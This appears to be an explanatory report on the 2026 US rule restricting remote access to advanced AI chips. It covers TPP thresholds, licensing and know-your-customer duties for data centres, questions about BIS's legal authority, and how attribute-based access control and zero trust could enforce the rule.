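# Enforcing compute export controls through access policies and usage monitoring at data centres

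## What do AI chip export controls cover, and where does rented computing power fit?

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on which advanced processors companies may send abroad, to which countries and for which users. The US rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern trade in goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. It introduced specific controls on AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to restrict China's access.

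These rules were developed around goods that cross borders, but a company can use a chip without owning it or being in the same country. A company in Beijing can rent chips that stay in Malaysia, sending its data and programs and receiving the results over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule titled "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (the remote access rule) has restricted some of these arrangements. Whether such restrictions work depends a good deal on the operator, the company that runs the data centre and gives customers use of its chips. The operator decides who gets an account and how many chips each customer can use, and it is usually the only party that can see when a customer exceeds a limit.

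### Exports, licences and the countries concerned

Three kinds of event can trigger the EAR: exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States by any means, or a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* mainly covers shipments from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines a transfer (in-country) as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. A server in Bangkok can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack if its owner puts it to a different use.

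Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some products that contain these chips belong to other categories, for instance because they also perform encryption. BIS marks these products with a ".z" paragraph so that the chip controls still apply to them.

A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the EAR would otherwise prohibit. Some licence requirements depend on the item and its destination. Others, known as end-use controls, depend on what the recipient will do with the item, and typically apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS also publishes whether it will presume approval, presume denial or decide case by case when it reviews applications. In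 January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on certain chips for China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe the change as a move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips. Among other conditions, applicants for these licences must disclose prospective remote users.

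The EAR's Country Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*). Hong Kong counts as part of China for these purposes, while Macau is outside the group and the chip rules name it separately. The chip controls depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where it is located, so a Singapore subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai is treated the same as the parent. "Covered company" here means any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is.

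### How BIS measures computing capacity

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). An article in National Law Review (2026) describes TPP as twice the peak multiply-accumulate rate, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the bulk of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Since a chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, multiplying by bit length makes the scores for the two comparable.

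Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a TPP of 15,832. With the rate in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, the calculation is:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

For a group of chips, BIS adds up each chip's TPP to get the aggregate TPP. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of 126,656. National Law Review puts Nvidia's newer B300 at about 54,000 per chip, and a rack of 72 at 3,888,000.

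TPP measures peak capacity, regardless of how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 100 H100s for four hours and a customer who rents them for a year both have access to 1,583,200 TPP, although the second can do about two thousand times as much computing. A TPP limit therefore restricts the size of the installation a customer may use, but capping the total amount of computing would also require a record of hours.

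### How companies rent chips

The remote access rule does not define "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware, software or technology. Several quite different types of business fit that description.

In the smallest kind of rental, a customer opens an account with a cloud service, orders a virtual machine with one or more AI chips attached, and pays by the hour or a shorter period. The provider's software picks the physical chips, and many customers use the same building at once. A customer who wants more control can rent whole servers and install its own software on them, but the provider then sees less of what happens inside the machines.

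Larger customers rent an entire cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips on a fast internal network, often for months or years. An operator may even build the facility for one tenant. This arrangement is the best suited to training a large model, and in one respect it is the easiest to supervise, since there is a single contract and a fixed number of chips to count.

A reseller buys capacity from an operator and sells it on, perhaps to another reseller. The operator's contract and invoices then name the reseller rather than the end user, and its login records may too. Tang and Tran cite reporting that actors linked to China have hidden behind such intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions to reach cloud providers.

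### Why renting fell outside the controls

The legal position goes back to when cloud computing was new. In reply to an October 2008 enquiry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said in an advisory opinion that supplying computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any item to the user. Providers therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If a user exported data produced on the rented machines, the provider would not ordinarily be the exporter.

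BIS said a provider would still be exporting if it sent controlled software, or non-public technical instructions for using the service, to the customer. Separate rules barred US persons from knowingly assisting certain missile, chemical or biological weapons activities, including by providing services. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

One part of the opinion bears on enforcement inside a data centre. In 2009, a standing permission called License Exception APP allowed companies to export some computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, either physically or remotely ("computationally"). The enquirer argued that a cloud could not comply because its software sent each job to whatever machine was free, so nobody could tell whether a given user was on a computer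 exported under the exception. BIS agreed, and said the condition did not apply where individual systems were indistinguishable in this way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the same reasoning to software five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned programs that customers run on a remote server without downloading them. BIS found that no software was exported when a user sent in data and got processed data back, even if the user was a foreign government. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that before the 2026 rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence.

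Both opinions were about the service, however, so BIS could still control the export of chips to the data centre, and a chip's licence can set conditions on who may use it afterwards. Tang and Tran report that members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, thought access limits "quite doable" for overseas data centres because the limits can be attached to the export. Chips that never leave the United States raise harder questions of legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export-control powers to cloud services, has passed the House of Representatives but has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for the bill, which makes it less clear that BIS already had the authority for everything in the 2026 rule.

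### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 rule

The October 2022 controls created the 3A090 and 4A090 classifications and restricted exports to China of the chips and computers they describe. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) extended the licence requirement to many more countries and gave more weight to where a company is headquartered. BIS would presume denial for shipments to Macau and D:5 countries and presume approval for other destinations. The presumption of approval did not apply to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country that wanted the chips delivered elsewhere.

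The October 2023 revision also restricted chips going to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. As National Law Review points out, the text did not say whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Many in the industry assumed that it was not, but BIS now states in its 2026 rule that the older control already applied where a covered company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS's reading is easiest to accept for a data centre filled with chips to serve one Chinese tenant. It is harder to reconcile with the general advice of 2009 and 2014 where a covered company was only the largest of several customers.

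In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the broader AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It took effect on 13 January and would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system and controlled the weights of some AI models. It included exceptions for destinations of less concern, one of which allowed a customer to receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS guidance that month instead encouraged exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the remote access rule removed most of it in November 2026.

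### Southeast Asia and the Moonshot allegation

Meanwhile, the trade in advanced US chips had shifted towards Southeast Asia. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers, buying far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Data centres there could rent computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled to China, and import figures alone cannot separate smuggling from rental.

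On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI on X of copying capabilities from a model made by the US company Anthropic to build its own model, Kimi K3. He added that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

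This remains an allegation, and Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that Kratsios had published no evidence. *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, by Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, reported that a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded" and that Moonshot did not immediately respond to the reporters. The press accounts also do not establish whether Moonshot owned the machines in Thailand or rented them. The difference matters a great deal legally, because buying restricted servers through a third country would be a familiar kind of export violation, while the legal status of renting them was in dispute.

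Even so, the accusation seems to have had an effect. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* cited a report by The Information that Kimi K3 was one of the main reasons for the proposed remote access rule. The same report quoted a lawyer at Baker McKenzie who doubted that the Commerce Department could enforce any regulation of remote access.

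### Where a rule can act

A government can limit what covered companies do with advanced chips by controlling chip sales. BIS grants or refuses the licence, and the exporter checks the buyer. This traditional method can be effective because an operator without chips has no computing power to rent out. Its weakness is that the exporter makes its checks before delivery, and the operator may take on new customers every week for years afterwards.

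Regulators can also enforce a rule through the chip itself. Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are running in. This would help to find smuggled chips but would do little about rental, because a chip in Thailand can serve a customer in Beijing without leaving the country listed in its export paperwork.

Export controls can also be enforced through the operator's access system, which consists of customer accounts, the software that assigns chips to customers, and usage meters. Access policies and usage monitoring apply here. Tang and Tran observe that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can, in principle, reduce or cut off a customer's access in real time. Using these systems for export control would require operators to know who their customers really are and to turn away some who pay well.

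## What must a data centre that rents out chips do under the November 2026 US rule?

Under the remote access rule, data centre operators outside the United States can rent chips to Chinese companies, but they need a licence before the computing power they provide exceeds a threshold. They therefore have to track how much capacity covered companies can use. The rule also gives chip sellers a strong reason to ask data centres who their customers are, so operators have to show their suppliers how they check customers.

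BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still accepting comments (until 19 January 2027). The main provision for data centres is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. It sets requirements for licences, customer information and reports, and operators have to work out which meters or access software they need to comply.

### What triggers the licence requirement

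Section 744.24 is an end-use control. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered items if it has knowledge that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for covered companies. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close US allies.

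The rule covers the advanced chips and servers under 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" products, and the associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip.

Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, and other companies often build them into servers in another country. The EAR can still apply under the foreign direct product rule, through which BIS controls certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR stays subject to it when built into a foreign-made board or server. BIS has also limited the "de minimis" provisions, which normally exempt foreign products with only a small proportion of controlled US parts.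 A company cannot rely on them if it has knowledge that the finished product will go to the restricted use.

A seller that lacks knowledge does not need a licence under this section unless BIS tells it that it does. WilmerHale reports that BIS can notify companies, individually or by amending the regulations, that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or destinations.

No licence exceptions are available, and BIS will review applications case by case. The policy on direct sales is stricter. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS still presumes denial when a covered company wants to acquire the chips itself, apart from a limited route for lower-performance chips going to China or Macau. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of renting a large cluster abroad than of buying one.

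### How much hardware is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS did not translate the threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review made its own estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
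| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A fixed threshold allows fewer chips with each hardware generation, because newer chips are more powerful. A company that rents whole racks can also go from just under the threshold to well over it by adding one rack. Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million TPP, just within the limit, and a fourth brings the total to almost 15.6 million.

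WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". It is about 45% of the 26,900,000 TPP a year that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer without a licence. However, that allowance was for chips delivered during a year and would have renewed each year, whereas the new threshold applies to the capacity that covered companies can reach, whenever the operator acquired the chips.

TPP does not account for rental time, so an operator could rent 750 H100s to a Chinese company for several years without a licence but would need one to rent it 800 for an afternoon. This makes compliance simpler in one way, because the operator can count the chips assigned to a customer without measuring how much the customer uses them. It also means that a covered company can train a larger model while staying below the threshold by training for longer.

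### One customer or all of them?

The threshold could apply to each covered company separately or to all of an operator's covered customers together. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s from the same data centre, each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they have access to about 14.2 million.

The wording used by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supports both readings. The preamble to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the control as covering access "to or for an entity" headquartered in the restricted places, but a few lines later refers to significant volumes provided to "companies". Law firms are similarly divided. Katten describes a limit on what a data centre provides to a single company, and advises operators to track the capacity allocated to each customer group. Jones Day's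 *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities" in the plural, as does Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

Some of these plurals may just be loose drafting. But unless BIS confirms the narrower reading, an operator that wants to be safe should keep both counts and apply the threshold to the combined total. The two counts are the same for a small provider with a single Chinese tenant. But a large public cloud with hundreds of Chinese business customers could exceed the combined threshold even if no single customer rents enough chips to train an advanced model.

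### Capacity spread across several sites

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so the buildings do not need a dedicated cable between them.

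This is easy to apply to a customer who trains one model across two campuses, but harder to apply to ordinary cloud services. Large providers commonly let customers manage machines in several countries from one account and copy data between them as a backup, even when no single job uses chips in more than one place. Whether this amounts to operating "as a unified whole" may depend on how much the sites share. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves covered companies from the rest, and identifies the aggregation method as one of the main subjects for comments to BIS.

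Providers pool their chips because customers are busy at different times, so setting some machines aside for a particular group of customers would leave more chips idle. But a separate pool would be much easier to count, and the operator could limit its size when installing the machines instead of relying on software to enforce the threshold afterwards.

### Access through another company

The words "to or for" extend the control beyond an operator's direct customers. The clearest case is a reseller that rents chips from an operator and passes them on to a covered company. BIS also has in mind companies that do the computing themselves on a covered company's behalf. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a passage of the preamble about customers from outside the D:5 countries who train models for a D:5 company, participate in that training, or provide models to one. (The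 rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, following an executive order.)

Providing models covers much more than training them to order. A Korean developer might rent 2,000 H100s in Japan, train a general-purpose language model and sell access to customers around the world, including a bank in Shanghai. The bank has received a model, but it did not commission the training and never used the 2,000 chips. Counting the developer's whole cluster would bring much ordinary commerce under the control. Counting only the chips that answer the bank's queries would be more proportionate, but the operator in Japan has no obvious way to know how many there are.

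An exporter is responsible for sales by its customer's customer only if it knows or has reason to know of them. Even so, an operator now has reason to ask a large tenant who its models are for, as well as who owns the tenant. The law firm Katten recommends that operators ask customers to state their intended uses, including model training. It also recommends contract terms that ban resale and restricted use, and that let the operator audit the customer and suspend or terminate service. The rule does not require these measures, but an operator without such terms might find it difficult to act on what it learned.

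### When a new customer counts as a transfer

The licence requirement also applies to customers who arrive after the chips are delivered. If a data centre switches from a permitted use to providing access above the threshold, BIS regards the switch as a transfer (in-country) that needs authorisation. Whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or another company, must get the licence, even if it had no part in the original export.

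Suppose an operator in Japan rents 600 H100s, or about 9.5 million TPP, to a Chinese company, which then asks for another 200. Granting the request would bring the total to about 12.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a BIS licence before assigning the additional chips, even if they had been in the building for years and its software could assign them in seconds.

A customer can also become a covered company through a change of ownership, without renting more chips. If a Shanghai group bought a Singapore company that was already renting 1,000 H100s, the customer's ultimate parent would change while its machines and login details stayed the same. An operator that checks ownership only when a customer opens an account could therefore miss that it now needs a licence. National Law Review reports that BIS's preamble gives avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs"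 as a reason for examining indirect control.

A supplier that ships covered items without a licence must notify the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will require BIS authorisation. According to National Law Review, the notice must also tell the recipient to follow the EAR's guidance on knowing its customers. The notice creates a record, so an operator that has received it will struggle to claim later that it did not know about the threshold.

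### What suppliers will ask

The rule may affect everyday practice mostly through Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1), which explains what a chip seller must do to show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use. BIS expects the seller to obtain enough information about the data centre's own know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to be able to give that information to BIS. The data centre operator therefore checks its customers, and the seller checks the operator's work.

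The operator must check whether anyone located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. This is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a start-up headquartered in London could have a controlling shareholder who lives in Beijing. The operator should find that out and tell its supplier, but having such a shareholder does not by itself make the start-up a covered company. Holland & Knight thinks the note may signal a wider interpretation of "ultimate parent" that includes control as well as ownership. If BIS adopted that interpretation, the start-up would be covered.

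A data centre operator can refuse to answer its supplier's questions, but under Note 3, a refusal or inability to provide sufficient information is a red flag, the EAR's term for a circumstance that should make an exporter suspicious. Unless the supplier can resolve the red flag before proceeding, it is presumed to know of a restricted use, and shipping without a licence would risk violating the EAR.

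This gives BIS some influence over operators that it could not easily inspect. An operator in Thailand may doubt that a US agency will bring a case against it, but it still needs a steady supply of chips, and its suppliers have a lot to lose. The pressure is strongest on operators that are expanding. One that has all the chips it needs has less reason to cooperate, and suppliers have little opportunity to question it after the sale.

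A seller can also learn only so much from an operator's paperwork. The operator can describe careful checks that it does not carry out, or its own customers may have deceived it. A file of customer records shows that the seller asked, which matters for its legal liability, but it does not establish who is using the chips.

### Operators that already serve covered companies

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how quickly BIS processes applications.

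The legal basis for this requirement is uncertain. No chip moves and the operator's use of its chips stays the same, so it is hard to identify a new export or transfer for the licence to authorise. WilmerHale observes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not specify which prohibition in the Export Administration Regulations these licences would lift for the operator. The stated consequence is also unusual, because BIS says that an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", not that its existing service is illegal. This suggests that BIS intends to rely mainly on its control over the operator's next purchase.

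The licence requirement has one exception, for "commercial recommender systems", which are programs that choose which products, posts or videos to show a user. BIS considers that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception allows Chinese internet companies to keep running some large services on chips abroad.

To qualify for the exception, a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. A shopping company that used one cluster both to rank products and to write descriptions of them would presumably lose the exception for that cluster. The operator might not notice the second use, because the machines and the customer would be the same. The supplier must also file a report with BIS, which Katten says must cover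 the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks performed.

Katten also found an apparent contradiction. In one passage of the preamble, BIS states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence, which would make the exception almost useless to them. The passage may be a drafting error, but Katten advises anyone who plans to use the exception to confirm first that it is available.

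### Extra requirements in five countries

The remote access rule separately requires a licence to send covered chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries, and will take into account how well each one controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

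Recipients with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the reports must give the date, the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, and the classification, model, TPP and quantity of the products.

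These reports will help BIS track where chips went. They are less useful for enforcing the limit on remote access, since they describe deliveries and not what customers do afterwards. The exemption does not free US companies from § 744.24. WilmerHale notes that the data centre control has no exception for operators headquartered in the United States, so an American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a destination licence but still needs a licence to give a covered company access above the threshold.

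It is less clear whether the rule adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight says it does, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule and most of the law firms name only the other five countries. The practical difference may be smaller than it appears, because shipments to much of the region already needed a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported after the May 2025 announcement that existing controls covered most countries in the Middle East. A company shipping chips to the Emirates should therefore expect to need a licence unless it can show that an exception applies.

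BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, its register of parties that generally need a licence to receive US goods.

### Did a limit already exist?

BIS claims that the 2023 controls already restricted some remote access. It relies on § 744.23(a)(3), which covers chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reads this provision as applying when such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's total compute.

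The older test looks at a customer's share of a data centre's capacity, while § 744.24 looks at the amount of computing power, so a customer can fall under one without the other. A Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre has 60% of the capacity but only about 9.5 million TPP. One that rents 10,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a larger data centre has only 10% of the capacity but about 158 million TPP. An operator has to watch both figures, and a customer's share can rise when other tenants leave, even if its own contract stays the same.

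BIS asks companies that violated the older control to submit voluntary self-disclosures, in which a company reports its own possible violation, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty. This could be awkward for operators that need a licence within 90 days. If an operator applies to keep serving a Chinese tenant that rents most of a data centre's capacity, the application would also show BIS that the operator's suppliers may have violated the older control, at least as BIS now reads it.

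The 2009 advisory opinion weighs against BIS's interpretation, and so does the fact that the 2023 text doesn't mention rentals. National Law Review treats the interpretation as retroactive and predicts that it will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia.

BIS's guidance from May 2025 raises another difficulty. According to Mondaq's summary, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud providers to train models for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons uses. If a licence had already been required whenever such a company was the main user, BIS would probably have mentioned it prominently in the guidance. The warning is compatible with such a requirement, because it also applied to smaller customers. Still, an operator that read the guidance in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the purpose of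 the computing mattered more than the tenant's share of the building.

BIS's reading is most plausible for chips bought to serve one Chinese tenant. It is less plausible when the tenant arrived later, because the exporter could not have known about that tenant at the time of export. The 50% threshold is harder to defend, because the words "for an entity" contain no percentage, and a company that used 45% of a data centre in 2024 could not have known that it was below the threshold BIS would announce in 2026.

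### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Critics can argue that renting out a computer is a service, so Congress would have to extend the Act before BIS could require a licence for it. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because BIS seems to regulate not only the export of chips but also a service that non-US companies provide.

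BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act helps this argument, and WilmerHale notes that Congress has described the bill as expanding the government's statutory authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

But the bill is not conclusive evidence. An agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has, to avoid years of litigation. Members of Congress may also vote for a bill because they want a clearer or broader law, without having decided what existing law permits.

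The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Companies already needed a licence to send advanced chips to covered companies, and the rule now applies when those companies use the same kinds of chips remotely. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule also follows the existing controls in form, since § 744.24 requires a licence to export or transfer chips, not to rent them out.

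This reasoning is strongest for chips that have not yet been shipped. Export controls have long depended on what a recipient will do with an item, so treating large-scale rental to a covered company as another restricted use is a modest extension. BIS's case is weaker when an operator gives a new customer access to chips that are already installed, because BIS must then treat a commercial decision inside a foreign data centre as a transfer. The 90-day requirement for existing services is the hardest to justify, since the operator has not changed anything. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) similarly distinguishes the added controls on exporting chips from the restrictions on using them once they are abroad.

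A court could therefore uphold part of the rule and reject the rest. In the meantime, an operator that considers the rule unlawful still has to buy chips from suppliers who intend to comply with it. According to the press release, BIS issued the rule "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

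### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review explains that a chip installed in a US data centre has not left the country, and that the EAR defines an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. A data centre in Japan would need a licence to rent 758 H100s to a company headquartered in Beijing, but this section would not require one for a data centre in Virginia.

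Other US laws may still restrict the Virginia data centre, including sanctions and the EAR's limits on assisting certain weapons programmes. But the gap is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, because the Beijing company could train the same model in either place. BIS may have thought a US facility easier to supervise, or doubted that the 2018 Act allowed it to regulate domestic services. Closing the gap would probably require legislation like the Remote Access Security Act.

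## How can an export rule be written as an access policy?

A large cloud service uses software to assign chips, often within seconds of an order, so a compliance officer cannot check each order against the EAR. To apply the remote access rule to every order, an operator has to write it as an access policy, a set of rules the software can use to grant or refuse requests. Security engineers have established methods for writing such policies, and a standards body has published a vocabulary for US export controls. No operator appears to have published a policy for the remote access rule, so the one below is only an illustration.

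### How attribute-based access control works

The most suitable method is attribute-based access control (ABAC). Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An ABAC system grants or denies a request by checking facts about the requester, the thing requested and the circumstances against a set of policies. Each fact, or attribute, has a name and a value, such as "headquarters: Germany" or "chips held: 600".

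Suppose a games studio in Seoul already rents 80 H100s in Japan and orders 40 more through the operator's website. The order goes to the enforcement point, the component that can grant or withhold access to the chips. In a cloud service, this would normally be the software that assigns machines to customers. Before assigning any, it sends the order to the decision point, which uses the policy to decide whether to allow it.

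The order may contain little more than an account number and a quantity, so the decision point has to look up the other facts the policy requires. Hu and colleagues call the sources of these facts policy information points. The operator's customer records might show the studio's headquarters and ultimate parent. The operator's inventory might list the type and location of the chips, and its allocation records might show how many chips each customer already has. If the policy permits the order, the decision point sends an approval to the enforcement point, which assigns the 40 chips.

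The operator should also log each request and the decision on it. Hu and colleagues warn that an organisation can lose accountability if it does not link each decision to a particular user. An export-control log would also need to record the value of every attribute at the time of the decision, because the operator may have to explain years later why it thought the studio had no Chinese parent company.

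Storing the facts separately from the rules makes both easier to change. If a Shanghai group bought the studio, the operator would update the ultimate parent in the customer records, and the next order would get a different decision under the same policy. If the US government added a country to Group D:5, the operator would only need to change one list in the policy, not the accounts.

However, every decision then depends on the people and databases that supply the facts. Hu and colleagues say that users should not be able to change the attributes that determine their own access. If customers can edit the headquarters field in their account settings, a covered company can enter "Germany" to get around the rule.

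### Why a list of names is not enough

Screening customers against a list of banned names would be simpler, and it works for companies that the operator must always refuse. It works badly for the remote access rule, which allows Chinese companies to rent chips up to a threshold and applies to many companies on no government list. A newly formed Singapore subsidiary would pass the check until somebody found out who owned it and added its name. According to Hu and colleagues, lists of approved users have a similar weakness, because users are approved once and keep their access until somebody remembers to remove them.

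Another common method is role-based access control, in which the operator assigns each customer a role that carries certain permissions. The operator could create one role for covered companies and another for everyone else, but it would need more because a covered company may also have a licence or an exempt use. Those three yes-or-no facts produce eight combinations, and an operator with sites in six countries with different rules would need 48 roles. Engineers call this problem "role explosion". Even with 48 roles, the operator could not tell from a covered company's role whether it can have another 100 chips, since that depends on how many chips covered companies hold that day.

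ABAC handles such cases better but costs more to build and maintain, and Hu and colleagues caution that its costs may exceed its benefits. An operator that leases its whole building to four tenants could manage with a spreadsheet and a compliance officer who approves each contract. ABAC makes more sense for a public cloud with thousands of customers who order machines without speaking to anyone.

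### Zero trust and repeated checks

An access decision that was correct when a customer signed up can be wrong six months later. The security principle of zero trust addresses this by checking each request and trusting no user or network by default. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), also written for NIST, divides the decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to allow access, and a policy administrator, which opens or closes the connection through the enforcement point. The engine can also withdraw an earlier approval.

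In a data centre, this would mean repeating the decision when a tenant's owner changes or its licence expires, even if the tenant has made no request. The operator might also have to repeat it when another covered company takes more chips.

Rose and colleagues use an airport to explain the limits of such checks. Passengers go through security and then move freely around the departure area, where everyone trusts them. Because the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, Rose and colleagues recommend putting checks as close as possible to what they protect. A tenant that rents whole servers and installs its own software is like a passenger who has already cleared security. Once the operator has decided how many servers to provide, the tenant controls who logs in to them.

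The Korea Economic Institute of America's 2026 paper *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute*, by trade compliance specialist ChangHee Kim, proposes using zero trust for export controls. Policies would set out which nationalities and types of project may use which clusters, how much computing they may use and how closely the operator should monitor them. Operators would build licence conditions into their automated systems. Kim also proposes a compute quota, which would limit a customer's total computing over a period.

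The strictest controls would apply to high-risk work, such as training military-relevant models. Trusted institutions in allied countries would get more freedom for lower-risk research, with audits afterwards. Kim recommends testing compute quotas in a few high-risk fields before extending them. Matching the checks to the risk seems sensible, since continuous checks are expensive and a university's work may pose little risk. But the operator has to know how risky a project is before choosing the checks, and a customer trying to evade the controls will describe its work as harmless.

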